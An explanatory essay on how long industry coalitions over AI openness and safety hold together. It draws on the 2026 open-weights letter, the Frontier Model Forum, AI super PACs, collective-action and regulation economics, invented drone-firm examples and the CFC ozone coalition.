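# How long industry coalitions on AI openness and AI safety last

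## What counts as an industry coalition, and as its breaking up

In December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open development of artificial intelligence. AIwire's *The IBM-Meta AI Alliance Promotes Safe and Open AI Progress* listed six notable absentees: OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud division. By August 2026 all but Apple had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting AI models that anyone can download. Amazon signed as a whole company.

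An industry coalition is two or more firms that publicly take a common position on policy through a letter, association, pledge or joint campaign. Competing firms often form them. Chemical makers, oil companies, carmakers, tobacco companies and internet platforms all did so when governments moved to regulate them, and several of those coalitions later split over the rule that had brought the members together. AI companies have formed theirs mainly around whether developers should be free to publish their models and what developers should do to keep the models safe. A legislator who receives a letter signed by hundreds of companies has to guess whether they will still hold the same position when a bill comes to a vote, perhaps two years later.

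### Open and closed models, and who earns money from them

An AI model's weights, or parameters, are the very large set of numbers, produced by training, that determine how it responds. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and modify it. If the developer keeps the weights and lets users reach the model only through its own service or a partner's, the model is closed. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source" because a developer can publish weights and still withhold the training data and code. *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* (Lazzaro, 2023) recounts that in 2023 researchers called Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest".

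The developer of a closed model charges for a subscription or for each use, and nobody else can sell the same model. A firm that publishes its weights gives up that exclusivity, since any company with enough computers can then offer the model, so it has to earn its money elsewhere. For sellers of chips and other hardware, this is no sacrifice. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Companies that build products on other firms' models also gain, because they can pick a cheaper model for routine work.

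Open-weight models are a clear threat to closed developers. In June 2026 the best ones were about four months behind the closed frontier, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, so a customer willing to wait four months could have a substitute for little more than the cost of running it. Axios expected a win for open models to make AI more like a commodity and squeeze margins at OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing to go public. But it also saw a risk to both firms if open models were restricted, because restrictions could make AI more expensive and slow its adoption. So even a closed developer thinking only of revenue has no obvious policy to back.

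Few large companies release only open or only closed models. AI Central lists open-weight releases from Google (Gemma 4) and OpenAI (gpt-oss), though both sell mostly closed models. Meta, which had done more than any other large company to popularise open weights, released its first closed model in April 2026. The table lists the main companies and what each sells.

| Company | Main business |
|---|---|
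| OpenAI | Develops ChatGPT; sells access to mostly closed models |
| Anthropic | Develops Claude; sells access to closed models |
| Google | Search, advertising and cloud computing; owns the AI laboratory Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Owns Facebook and Instagram; earns its money from advertising |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing; a major early investor in OpenAI |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud computing; an investor in Anthropic |
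| Nvidia | Designs the chips on which most AI models run |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk's rocket company, which now owns the AI developer xAI |
| IBM | Computing services for businesses; co-founder of the AI Alliance |
| Palantir | Builds custom AI platforms for companies and government agencies |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Venture capital firm with large AI investments |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier developers, meaning they train models at or near the highest current capability. Meta and xAI compete for the same position.

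Firms line up behind "openness" or "safety" because each word names both an argument and a way of doing business. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, reported that companies in the closed camp gave both competition and safety as reasons for keeping their models closed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave the substance of the safety reason in July 2026, when he said that developers find it very hard to put guardrails on open-weight models or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw weights once they have released them. The signatories of the open-weights letter conceded that last point, but argued that outsiders can inspect an open model and find its flaws, that defenders against cyberattack need models as capable as the attackers', and that a closed model can fail in ways nobody outside the company can detect.

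Both camps appeal to safety, and each camp's argument favours what most of its members sell. Amodei acknowledged that some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open models to protect its business. He denied that the company had ever advocated one and asked instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. For most of these firms, conviction and revenue support the same position, so their arguments can't show which came first. Cases where the two diverge are more informative. Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed, they depend on the same closed business model as Anthropic, the one frontier laboratory that declined. They may have found the letter persuasive, or they may have judged that signing would do them no harm or that being seen to refuse would.

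### Five forms of coalition, by what membership costs

That last possibility matters because firms give up far more to join some coalitions than others. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. They call an act or statement a costly signal if a firm that did not mean it would lose a lot by making it. Joining a coalition can fall almost anywhere between the two.

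A one-off letter requires the least commitment of any kind of coalition. A company needs only an executive's approval and a logo to join, and it pays no fee and takes on no later duty. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies on the open-weights letter on the day of its publication, July 24, and Microsoft reported more than 270 companies and organisations by August 3. A list can grow that fast only if joining requires very little. Signers also have nothing to resign from afterwards, so a letter shows their position on the date they signed but very little about the months that follow.

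A standing trade association charges dues and employs staff who lobby on its members' behalf. TechNet, an American association of technology companies, offers lobbying in Washington and all 50 states, and ProPublica's *Technology Network* puts its 2023 revenue at $13.7 million. The dues are modest for a large member. Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY24* lists 20 associations that each received at least $25,000, including the US Chamber of Commerce, which received between $500,000 and $999,999, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which received between $100,000 and $499,000. The greater drawback is probably loss of control, since the association lobbies in the name of all its members and some will disagree with some of its positions. Large payments also don't guarantee that an association will survive. The Internet Association closed at the end of 2021,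 though it was the only entry in the top payment band of Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY21*.

A technical safety body asks for less money and more disclosure. The main example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. Its operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), and it comes from members' fees. Spread evenly over six members, the later figure is half a million dollars each, roughly what Microsoft alone pays the Chamber of Commerce. The admission criteria are more demanding than the fee. Under the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* rules, a firm must:

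- publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose public safety and societal risks;
- publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them;
- show that it has review processes that could delay or suspend a model's deployment;
- commit to at least three years of financial support.

In March 2025 the members also signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A firm that left would presumably lose access to this information.

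The Frontier Model Forum's narrow scope makes it easier to hold together. According to its *Our mission* page, it does not lobby, so two companies can both sit on its board while funding opposite sides of a fight in Congress. If such a body lasts a long time without open disputes, that is good evidence that its members value the technical exchange, but weak evidence that they agree about legislation.

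A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a firm that no law enforces. Signing one costs about as much as signing a letter. The larger expense comes later, when the firm has to hire auditors or delay a product, so a company can abandon a commitment without ever withdrawing from it. In September 2026 six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized one of its terms as "police yourselves".

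The jointly funded election campaign is the most expensive form of coalition. In the United States it is usually run through a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and related groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to opposing networks. The larger one, Leading the Future, favours lighter regulation and had $31.5 million in hand at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First, which supports tighter rules, is linked to a non-profit that received $20 million from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7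 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose a single candidate, Alex Bores of New York.

These campaigns only loosely fit the idea of a coalition of firms. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Leading the Future had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, and that $75 million of it came from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. The only company among the top donors, the AI search firm Perplexity, gave $100,000. Greg Brockman's gift is strong evidence of what he wants, but weaker evidence of OpenAI's policy. Sledge noted that Anthropic stipulated that the non-profit could not spend the company's money on elections.

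### Three measures of durability

Durability is how long a common position lasts, and there are three separate ways to measure it. Membership is how many members remain. Stated position is what members say in testimony, official filings and interviews, compared with what they said at the start. Conduct is what they do with their money, lobbyists and products.

Membership, stated position and conduct can give different answers for the same coalition. Suppose that four makers of delivery drones, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, form an association in 2030 to oppose a bill that would require a licence for every drone. Two years later all four still pay their dues, but Cedar's chief executive has told a parliamentary committee that licences would be reasonable for heavy drones. Dogwood repeats the association's line in public but has quietly hired a lobbyist to help the bill pass, because it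 already holds the safety certificates that a licence would require and its competitors do not. The coalition still has all four companies by membership, but it has lost Cedar by stated position and Dogwood by conduct. A newspaper that counted members would call the coalition solid, though only Alder and Birch still hold to its original purpose on all three measures.

If Birch resigns to save the dues but keeps lobbying against the bill on its own, the coalition's membership drops to three, but opposition to the bill is as strong as before. A publicized resignation can matter less than lobbying that gets no attention.

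Conduct is the most informative of the three and the hardest to observe. Companies in the United States must disclose which subjects they lobby on, but not which side they took. Campaign spending is easier to trace, and it can change well before membership does. Both AI networks were still in place in October 2026, but Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, after months of public anger over data centres and jobs. Hardly anyone asks to have their name removed from a letter, so a letter coalition measured by membership will seem to last indefinitely.

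### How members defect

A member defects when it moves away from the coalition's common position. The clearest form of defection is exit, when the firm resigns, lets its membership lapse or withdraws its signature. Exits are the easiest form to study because they have a date and often a press release, but a history that relies on them alone will tend to undercount defections and date them too late.

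A firm can also dissent in public, whether or not it leaves. Amodei's statement on the open-weights letter is a careful example. Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control, but disputed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei's counterexample was biology, where an attacker might quickly weaponise a virus while a defence took years to build. Anthropic had never signed the letter, so this was not a defection, though the same statement from a signatory would have been.

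Silence is harder to classify. A member that stops repeating the common position may have changed its mind, or may just be occupied with other business. An observer learns even less from a non-member's silence. Apple is missing from both AIwire's account of the AI Alliance and the open-weights letter, but one cannot infer its view of open models from that.

Hedging means backing both sides of a policy dispute, for example by paying dues to one association that opposes a bill and to another that supports it. The firm then has allies on both sides and can claim credit whichever wins. A large company could easily do this (Microsoft lists 20 associations), but belonging to many associations doesn't prove hedging. An observer would have to find two of them on opposite sides of the same bill.

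Finally, a member can stay in the association and ask for an exemption. If Cedar keeps opposing the drone law but persuades legislators to exempt drones under two kilograms, the only kind it sells, the association keeps its name, dues and slogan, but Cedar no longer has a reason to fight. This kind of defection may be the most useful to a legislator who wants to pass a bill, because it shows which concession will end a particular firm's opposition.

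### What a lawmaker needs to know

A firm's commercial interests may help predict when it will leave a coalition, since it has reason to leave once the coalition's position no longer suits what it sells. But its main source of revenue is not a complete guide, as Google and OpenAI both signed the open-weights letter. Other possible predictors include what the firm would lose by leaving, a shift in the debate from a general principle to a specific bill, pressure from governments, and the convictions of the people in charge.

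The other question is how much a coalition's agreement should matter to a lawmaker while it lasts. Rivals have reasons to contradict one another, so when they agree on a technical fact, or accept a rule that will cost them all money, a legislator can learn something that one company's word could not establish. But firms may also agree because the statement is vague, because signing requires nothing of them, or because the rule would hurt someone outside the group. The two questions are connected, because a legislator who knows what would make a firm leave also knows what its support depends on.

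## Why rival firms lobby together and when it stops paying

A company that pays nothing towards a campaign against a bill gains as much as its competitors do if the campaign succeeds. Economists call this free riding, and it makes industry coalitions harder to explain. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people or firms with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, contrary to what social scientists had often assumed. Every member would prefer the others to pay, and in a large group one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to the result. A rational member of a large group therefore contributes nothing unless it is forced to or offered something extra in return. Olson thought this would hold even if the members agreed unanimously on the goal and how to reach it.

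### How small groups get around free riding

In Olson's account, a member of a small group will act alone if it would gain even after paying the whole cost. This is the case when F × V > C, where V is the group's total gain, F is the member's share of it and C is the cost. Suppose an industry would save 100 a year by defeating a tax, and the campaign costs 20. A firm that would get 30 percent of the saving gains 30, so it would pay for the campaign by itself. If the industry has ten equal firms, each saves only 10, so none would pay for the campaign alone and they have to agree on how to split the bill. They may succeed because each can see that its refusal might wreck the campaign, but any of them can also hold out for a smaller contribution. With a thousand equal firms, nobody would notice one refusal, so Olson expected no campaign without compulsion or some other reward.

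Even a firm that pays for lobbying alone will spend less than would be best for the industry as a whole, because it stops when its own share of the benefit no longer covers the next dollar. Its smaller rivals already get that much lobbying for free and see no reason to add more. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The surveys of American trade associations that he collected fit the idea. Of 421 associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members, and in almost half of trade associations a handful of members bore nearly half the cost. This is only modest support, since other theories might predict the same pattern. Funding for the super PAC Leading the Future is even more lopsided, with nearly all of it coming from four people.

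Larger groups need selective incentives, Olson's (2008) term in *collective action* for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has paid its share. Trade associations offer members statistics, technical research, credit references on customers and help with collecting bills, none of which non-members get. Olson concluded that large lobbying organisations owe much of their strength to such services, and that their political power is a by-product. These services can help an association last, because a firm that joined for them may keep paying long after it has stopped caring about the cause.

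### What an industry asks for

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. An industry with political power can seek cash subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, measures that weaken substitutes or strengthen complementary products, and legally enforced price-fixing. Cash is less attractive than it sounds because new firms would enter the industry to share it. Limits on entry benefit existing firms and also keep newcomers from sharing the gains.

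Stigler's main example was the railroads' fight against trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more, because those competed with the trains. Weight limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the roads were better, and where the average rail journey was longer, which made trucks less of a threat to the railroads. These three factors accounted for about half of the differences between states in the limits on four-wheeled trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheeled ones. Stigler also tried to explain in this way when states began to license occupations, but the results were much weaker.

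Fifty years later, a critic in ProMarket wrote that overclaiming was perhaps the article's most notable weakness, and gave the sentence about industries acquiring regulation as the main example. Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Drug companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large established firms can afford much more easily than small innovators. So a lawmaker who finds that a company would profit from a safety rule still doesn't know whether the rule is good.

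### Raising rivals' costs

Firms in an industry rarely all have the same interests, and some may support a rule because it burdens their competitors more than themselves. This strategy is called raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out its competitors and hopes to recover the money afterwards. A firm that raises its rivals' costs need not lose money first, and it can profit even if they all survive, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the price goes up. For example, a compulsory product standard might shut out competitors while costing a firm that already meets it almost nothing. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, recount an early case from American mining, where an industry-wide wage agreement was suspected of serving this purpose. Salop and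 Scheffman noted that such an agreement would hurt small, labour-intensive firms more than large, mechanised ones.

Their model has one large firm and many small ones that sell at whatever the market price is. If a rule does not change demand itself, the large firm is sure to profit when:

**rise in its own average cost < rise in small firms' marginal cost ÷ (1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × f))**

Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit, and *s* is the large firm's market share. The elasticity *e* measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and *f* measures how strongly the small firms expand their output when it does. The right-hand side is how far the market price rises if the large firm keeps its output the same. If *s* is 0.5, *e* is 0.5 and *f* is 2, the divisor is 1.5. A rule that adds 3 to the small firms' marginal cost then raises the price by 2, and the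 large firm gains if the rule adds less than 2 to its own average cost. If customers are more willing to go without, with *e* at 2, the price rises by only 1. The strategy therefore works best where customers have few alternatives. Even when the inequality holds, the firm may have had a motive other than profit for supporting the rule.

Small firms can benefit from government regulation. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, Stigler found, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8 percent. Stigler argued that this happened because political strength is less unequal among firms than market strength. A generous allowance can lead a small firm to support a rule that would otherwise have ruined it.

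### Bootleggers and Baptists

A firm that wants a rule for commercial reasons benefits from an ally that wants it for moral ones. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had reviewed proposed rules for the US government in the 1970s, was surprised to find that some industry representatives feared the removal of costly regulations. His paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking, and this gave the laws a public justification. Bootleggers supported them because they made more money selling alcohol illegally when their legal competitors were closed.

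Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), added that such alliances need both partners, because moral appeals and campaign money each tend to fail alone. The commercial partner also cares about the details of a rule, while the moral one may care mainly about the principle. Bootleggers, for example, would never have backed a Sunday ban on drinking alcohol rather than selling it. In 1977 Congress required costly scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, at all new coal-fired power stations, even those that burned clean coal. This pleased most environmental groups and also the producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, who would otherwise have lost customers to cleaner western coal. If Congress had set a limit on emissions and let each power station choose how to meet it, the coal producers would have had much less reason to support the law.

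An alliance of this kind can therefore break when a general aim becomes a draft law and the members have to choose between versions. It can also break when the politics change. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of Yandle's theory by a later regulatory economist, found the pattern under several administrations, though the moral arguments that won varied greatly from one to the next. Finally, an alliance can break when the commercial partner's business changes. Yandle's example was the telephone company AT&T, whose regulated monopoly kept it out of new fields that microwave and satellite technology had opened up. As those fields became more profitable than the protected one, the protection lost its appeal.

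Yandle distinguished between Baptists, who support a regulation on principle, and bootleggers, who profit from it. AI companies are hard to sort this way because most of them would profit from the policies they believe in. The distinction is easier to apply to individual clauses of a bill. A company that supports the clauses that burden its rivals and opposes those that burden itself is behaving like a bootlegger, whatever its executives believe.

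### When a member stays and when it leaves

Olson's account of what a member gains from a group leads to a rough condition for a single firm. It stays in a coalition while:

**(change in the odds of winning due to its membership × value of winning) + private benefits of membership > dues + reputational cost**

The *change in the odds* is how much more likely the coalition is to succeed with this firm than without it. It is close to zero for one signatory among hundreds but may be substantial for one of four large companies. The *value of winning* is what the firm would gain from the coalition's preferred outcome, and it is negative if that outcome would hurt the firm. *Private benefits* are whatever the firm gets only as a member, such as shared technical information, access to officials or avoiding a public row over leaving. *Dues* include staff time as well as fees. *Reputational cost*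 is the harm that being seen in the coalition does to the firm's standing with customers, officials, the public or its employees.

A firm that gains market share can start to benefit from a law it once lobbied to block, even if its opinions stay the same. Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, the four invented drone makers, formed an association to block a licensing law. Suppose the law would cost each firm 50 a year, whatever its size, but would also raise the price of drones, so that customers paid 100 a year more in total. Each firm would receive a part of that 100 equal to its market share. With 20 percent of the market, Dogwood would receive 20 and pay 50, so blocking the law would be worth 30 a year to it. With 60 percent, it would receive 60 and pay 50, so blocking the law would lose it 10 a year. Dogwood therefore changes sides when its share passes 50 percent.

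Suppose also that Dogwood's membership raises the chance of blocking the law by 10 percentage points and brings the firm private benefits worth 2, while dues and reputational harm total 4.

| Dogwood's market share | Value of blocking the law | Value of membership | Cost of membership | What Dogwood does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 | Stays |
| 30% | 20 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 | Could go either way |
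| 40% | 10 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 4 | Leaves, but still hopes the law fails |
| 60% | −10 | −1 + 2 = 1 | 4 | Leaves and favours the law |

When Dogwood has between 30 and 50 percent of the market, it is a free rider. It wants the law to fail but leaves Alder, Birch and Cedar to pay for the lobbying. Its resignation at 40 percent would therefore not mean that it supported licensing. If the private benefits were worth 6 instead of 2, Dogwood would remain a member at every share in the table, even at 60 percent, where it wants the association to lose. A firm in that position has good reason to pay its dues and do nothing else, or to argue inside the association for a weaker campaign.

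Dogwood's growth has the opposite effect on its rivals. If Alder, Birch and Cedar divide the remaining market equally, each firm's share falls from about 27 percent to about 13 percent, and the value to it of blocking the law rises from about 23 to about 37. When a coalition loses its largest member, the remaining members may therefore be more determined to block the law.

### A firm that sells to both camps

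Elm, an invented chip maker, supplies every drone maker and earns 200 a year from them. It pays no licence fee. If customers buy as many drones as before at the higher price, Elm sells as many chips and the law doesn't affect its earnings. If the higher price reduces drone sales by 5 percent, Elm loses 10 a year, so it would like the law to fail. If the law also requires a tracking chip in every drone, Elm may gain more than it loses and want the law to pass.

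Elm doesn't care which drone maker has the larger share, so the change that drove Dogwood out doesn't affect Elm's interest. But Elm's customers now disagree. Suppose that blocking the law is worth 10 to Elm and that joining the association would raise the odds of blocking it by 10 percentage points. Joining would then be worth 1. Dogwood, with 60 percent of the market, buys chips that earn Elm 120 a year, and if it moved a tenth of its orders elsewhere in protest, Elm would lose 12. Elm would be wiser to keep quiet or to hedge.

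Stigler wrote that butter producers want to suppress margarine and encourage the production of bread, which complements butter. AI models are to chips roughly what bread is to butter, so a chip maker should be a steady ally of whoever wants people to build and run more models. It has much less reason to take sides between open-weight and closed developers when both buy its chips.

### How a lobby differs from a price cartel

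Economists have studied price cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high, more closely than lobbying coalitions. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) argued that cartel members have to detect cheating because a member who secretly cuts its price gains more than one who keeps the agreement. If a rival has a 1 percent chance of hearing about any one secret discount, it has a 63 percent chance of hearing about at least one of a hundred, and is almost certain to hear about at least one of a thousand. A careful cheat therefore offers discounts to only a few large buyers, and its rivals must work out from their lost customers whether someone has cheated or they have been unlucky. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this with a dice game. Losing 20 rounds out of 50 when 15 losses are expected proves little, but after losing 400 out of 1,000, most players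 would decide that the die was unfair.

A cartel is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. When there are few firms, a member may stay because leaving would noticeably lower the price it receives, but when there are many, one departure hardly changes the price, so leaving is profitable. A lobby's stability depends in the same way on how much one firm's departure changes the odds of winning. Much as a cartel member can cheat in secret, a lobby member can quietly lobby for the other side, which would not appear in a published list of members.

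Olson explained why lobbies can survive departures that would destroy a cartel. A firm outside a price agreement can expand its sales at the members' expense, so a cartel usually needs nearly every firm, and a single holdout can demand major concessions for its cooperation. If a lobby wins a tax cut, a firm that stayed out benefits without taking anything from the members. Free riders only irritate a lobby, but a former member who testifies for the other side can do real damage. A lobby also has less power to punish a member, since it can do little more than expel the firm and withdraw its services, while a cartel can respond to cheating by cutting prices.

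Cartel members must police their agreement for as long as it lasts, whereas the state enforces a law against members and outsiders alike. Firms that want a law passed need to stay together only until it passes, and if they separate afterwards, it may only be because they have finished. Firms that want to block a law must stay together every time the bill comes back. Other things being equal, a blocking coalition is harder to hold together, and its members' market shares have more time to change.

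American antitrust law lets rival companies lobby together for a law that would restrict competition, even though a private agreement to the same effect might be illegal. In 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court considered a complaint by 41 Pennsylvania truck operators against 24 eastern railroads, which had hired a public relations firm to campaign for laws against their competitors. The Court ruled that punishing the railroads under antitrust law for the campaign would violate the constitutional right to petition the government, according to MTSU's *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc*.

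In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace of AI development and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed on the same day (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The subscribers argue that customers are harmed when rivals agree to move more slowly than they would under competition, but they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety conversations, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that work on safety need not wait for one. Companies that fear such suits have a further reason to ask for a law rather than agree among themselves.

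### Convictions, employees and uncertain interests

A purely economic account leaves out people who want something other than money. Olson conceded that altruists might act for a group, but thought this rarely mattered, and said his theory was not particularly useful for religious and philanthropic organisations. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, argues that politics, technology and culture affect which groups organise, as well as economics and group size. Yandle's 1983 article described regulation as a market, but ended by insisting that people and their ideas make a difference, citing the regulators who had opened up the airlines and other industries.

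A founder who controls a company can make the same kind of difference. Suppose a law would cost the company 30 a year, but its founder believes the law would prevent a disaster and would gladly give up 100 a year for that. The company will support the law, although anyone who looked only at its accounts would have predicted the opposite. The condition can cover this case if the value of winning includes what the law is worth to the founder. But an analyst who estimates that worth only after seeing what the company did can explain any decision. A useful estimate has to come from earlier evidence, preferably from occasions when acting on the founder's convictions cost money.

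Employees can push a company to leave a coalition or to stay in it. If skilled researchers threaten to resign over the coalition, the company has to count the expense of replacing them as part of the reputational damage from staying. If they believe in the cause, the company may lose them by leaving. Their views are likely to matter more where few people have the necessary skills and competitors are eager to hire them.

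Companies may also not know whether a law would help or hurt them, as closed developers may not when someone proposes restricting open-weight models. Suppose that Dogwood, in the drone example, thinks it is equally likely to end up with 20 percent or 60 percent of the market. Blocking the law is then worth 10 to it on average, halfway between 30 and −10. That is too little to justify membership at the costs in the table, but enough for it to sign a letter that cost nothing. This uncertainty can help a broad coalition form, because firms that would end up on opposite sides do not yet know it. They find out when their market shares settle or when a bill specifies who must pay.

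## How coalitions against ozone, climate, car-emission and tobacco rules came apart

In American disputes over ozone, climate, car emissions and cigarettes, companies formed coalitions to influence government rules and later split. We know when most of the departures happened, and the companies usually gave reasons, so we can ask whether a firm left because its interests had changed, because membership had become embarrassing, or because the coalition had already won.

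### Ozone: the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, once cooled refrigerators and air conditioners and propelled the contents of spray cans. They do not burn, are not toxic, and were cheap to make. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American chemical company, was the largest producer. Smith (1998) put its 1985 share at half of the American market and 27 percent of the world market, although CFCs made up only 2 percent of its sales.

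The US government banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the rules to other uses, and DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of CFC producers and users. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, put its membership at about 500 companies. The Alliance opposed further limits, and DuPont argued that any new ones should apply in all countries. DuPont had a commercial reason for this position. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report an estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the spray-can ban, while European producers went on selling CFCs for aerosols.

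In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring had fallen about 40 percent since the 1960s. EPA officials began to say that only an immediate 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up. In mid-1986 DuPont's scientists calculated that continued growth in production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. One of them, Joe Steed, and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, concluded that strict American regulation was coming unless industry acted first. In September 1986 the Alliance accepted international controls, three months before formal treaty negotiations began.

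Historians disagree about who moved first. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, wrote that DuPont single-handedly destroyed the industry's united front, and Smith wrote that DuPont's partners in the Alliance felt betrayed. Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont had worked through the Alliance to win over companies that used CFCs, and had waited for the Alliance's announcement before making its own. The timing supports Maxwell and Briscoe, at least for 1986. DuPont probably led the change from inside the American coalition and broke only with the European producers, who suspected that it had made a breakthrough in substitutes. If so, the Alliance lost no members in 1986, although it gave up the position it had existed to defend.

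DuPont's real break with its allies came in 1988. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that governments signed in September 1987, required a 50 percent cut in CFC production over about a decade. DuPont endorsed it without enthusiasm. A company spokeswoman had told the Los Angeles Times (*46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*) that cutbacks imposed by treaty were unnecessary. In early March 1988 the chairman, Richard Heckert, refused to halt production after three senators had reminded the company of its 1970s promise to stop if CFCs proved harmful. Three weeks later, DuPont called for a total phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. It acted alone, and its longtime political allies worried that they would not be able to get supplies for billions of dollars' worth of existing equipment.

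DuPont attributed the decision to science. Days earlier, an international panel had reported that ozone over populated parts of the United States and Europe had dropped by as much as 3 percent since 1969. DuPont's atmospheric scientist Mac McFarland was the panel's only industry member. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. The panel's findings explain the speed of the reversal, but they explain less about what DuPont did in 1986, when it still described the scientific uncertainties as large and saw no immediate hazard at current emission levels. The company also had not changed its mind in the autumn of 1987, when an Antarctic expedition found high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet.

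The commercial explanation is that DuPont stood to make more money from substitutes than from CFCs. It had made little from the two most common CFCs since the late 1970s, and their inflation-adjusted price had not risen for more than a decade. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much and face fewer competitors, because making them took advanced chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars. But customers would not switch while the cheap product was available, so DuPont needed governments to limit it. DuPont came close to saying this in 1986, when it complained that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentives to bring substitutes to market. It estimated that doing so would take about five years with those incentives.

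DuPont did not have substitutes ready to sell, however. Smith records that it spent nothing on them in the early 1980s and raised its research to the company's normal level only after the treaty. According to Falkner, it then committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, the largest such effort in the industry. Profits were also smaller than DuPont had expected. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of buying its solvents, and Congress taxed the windfall from restricted CFC supplies and scheduled a ban on one of the main replacements. DuPont was betting that its laboratories could develop substitutes, and it could afford to lose because CFCs were a small part of its business.

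Fear of liability, a third explanation, has the least evidence. Maxwell and Briscoe, whose study drew on DuPont officials, do not list lawsuits among the company's motives. Still, DuPont had promised to stop in newspaper advertisements and before Congress, and breaking that promise after its own scientist had helped to establish the harm would have been awkward in front of legislators and possibly a jury. DuPont officials denied that the senators' letter had influenced them, though they skipped the senator behind the letter when they toured the Capitol to announce the new policy. The threat of American regulation and the prospect of a market for substitutes probably moved DuPont in 1986, and the new measurements of ozone probably fixed the date in 1988.

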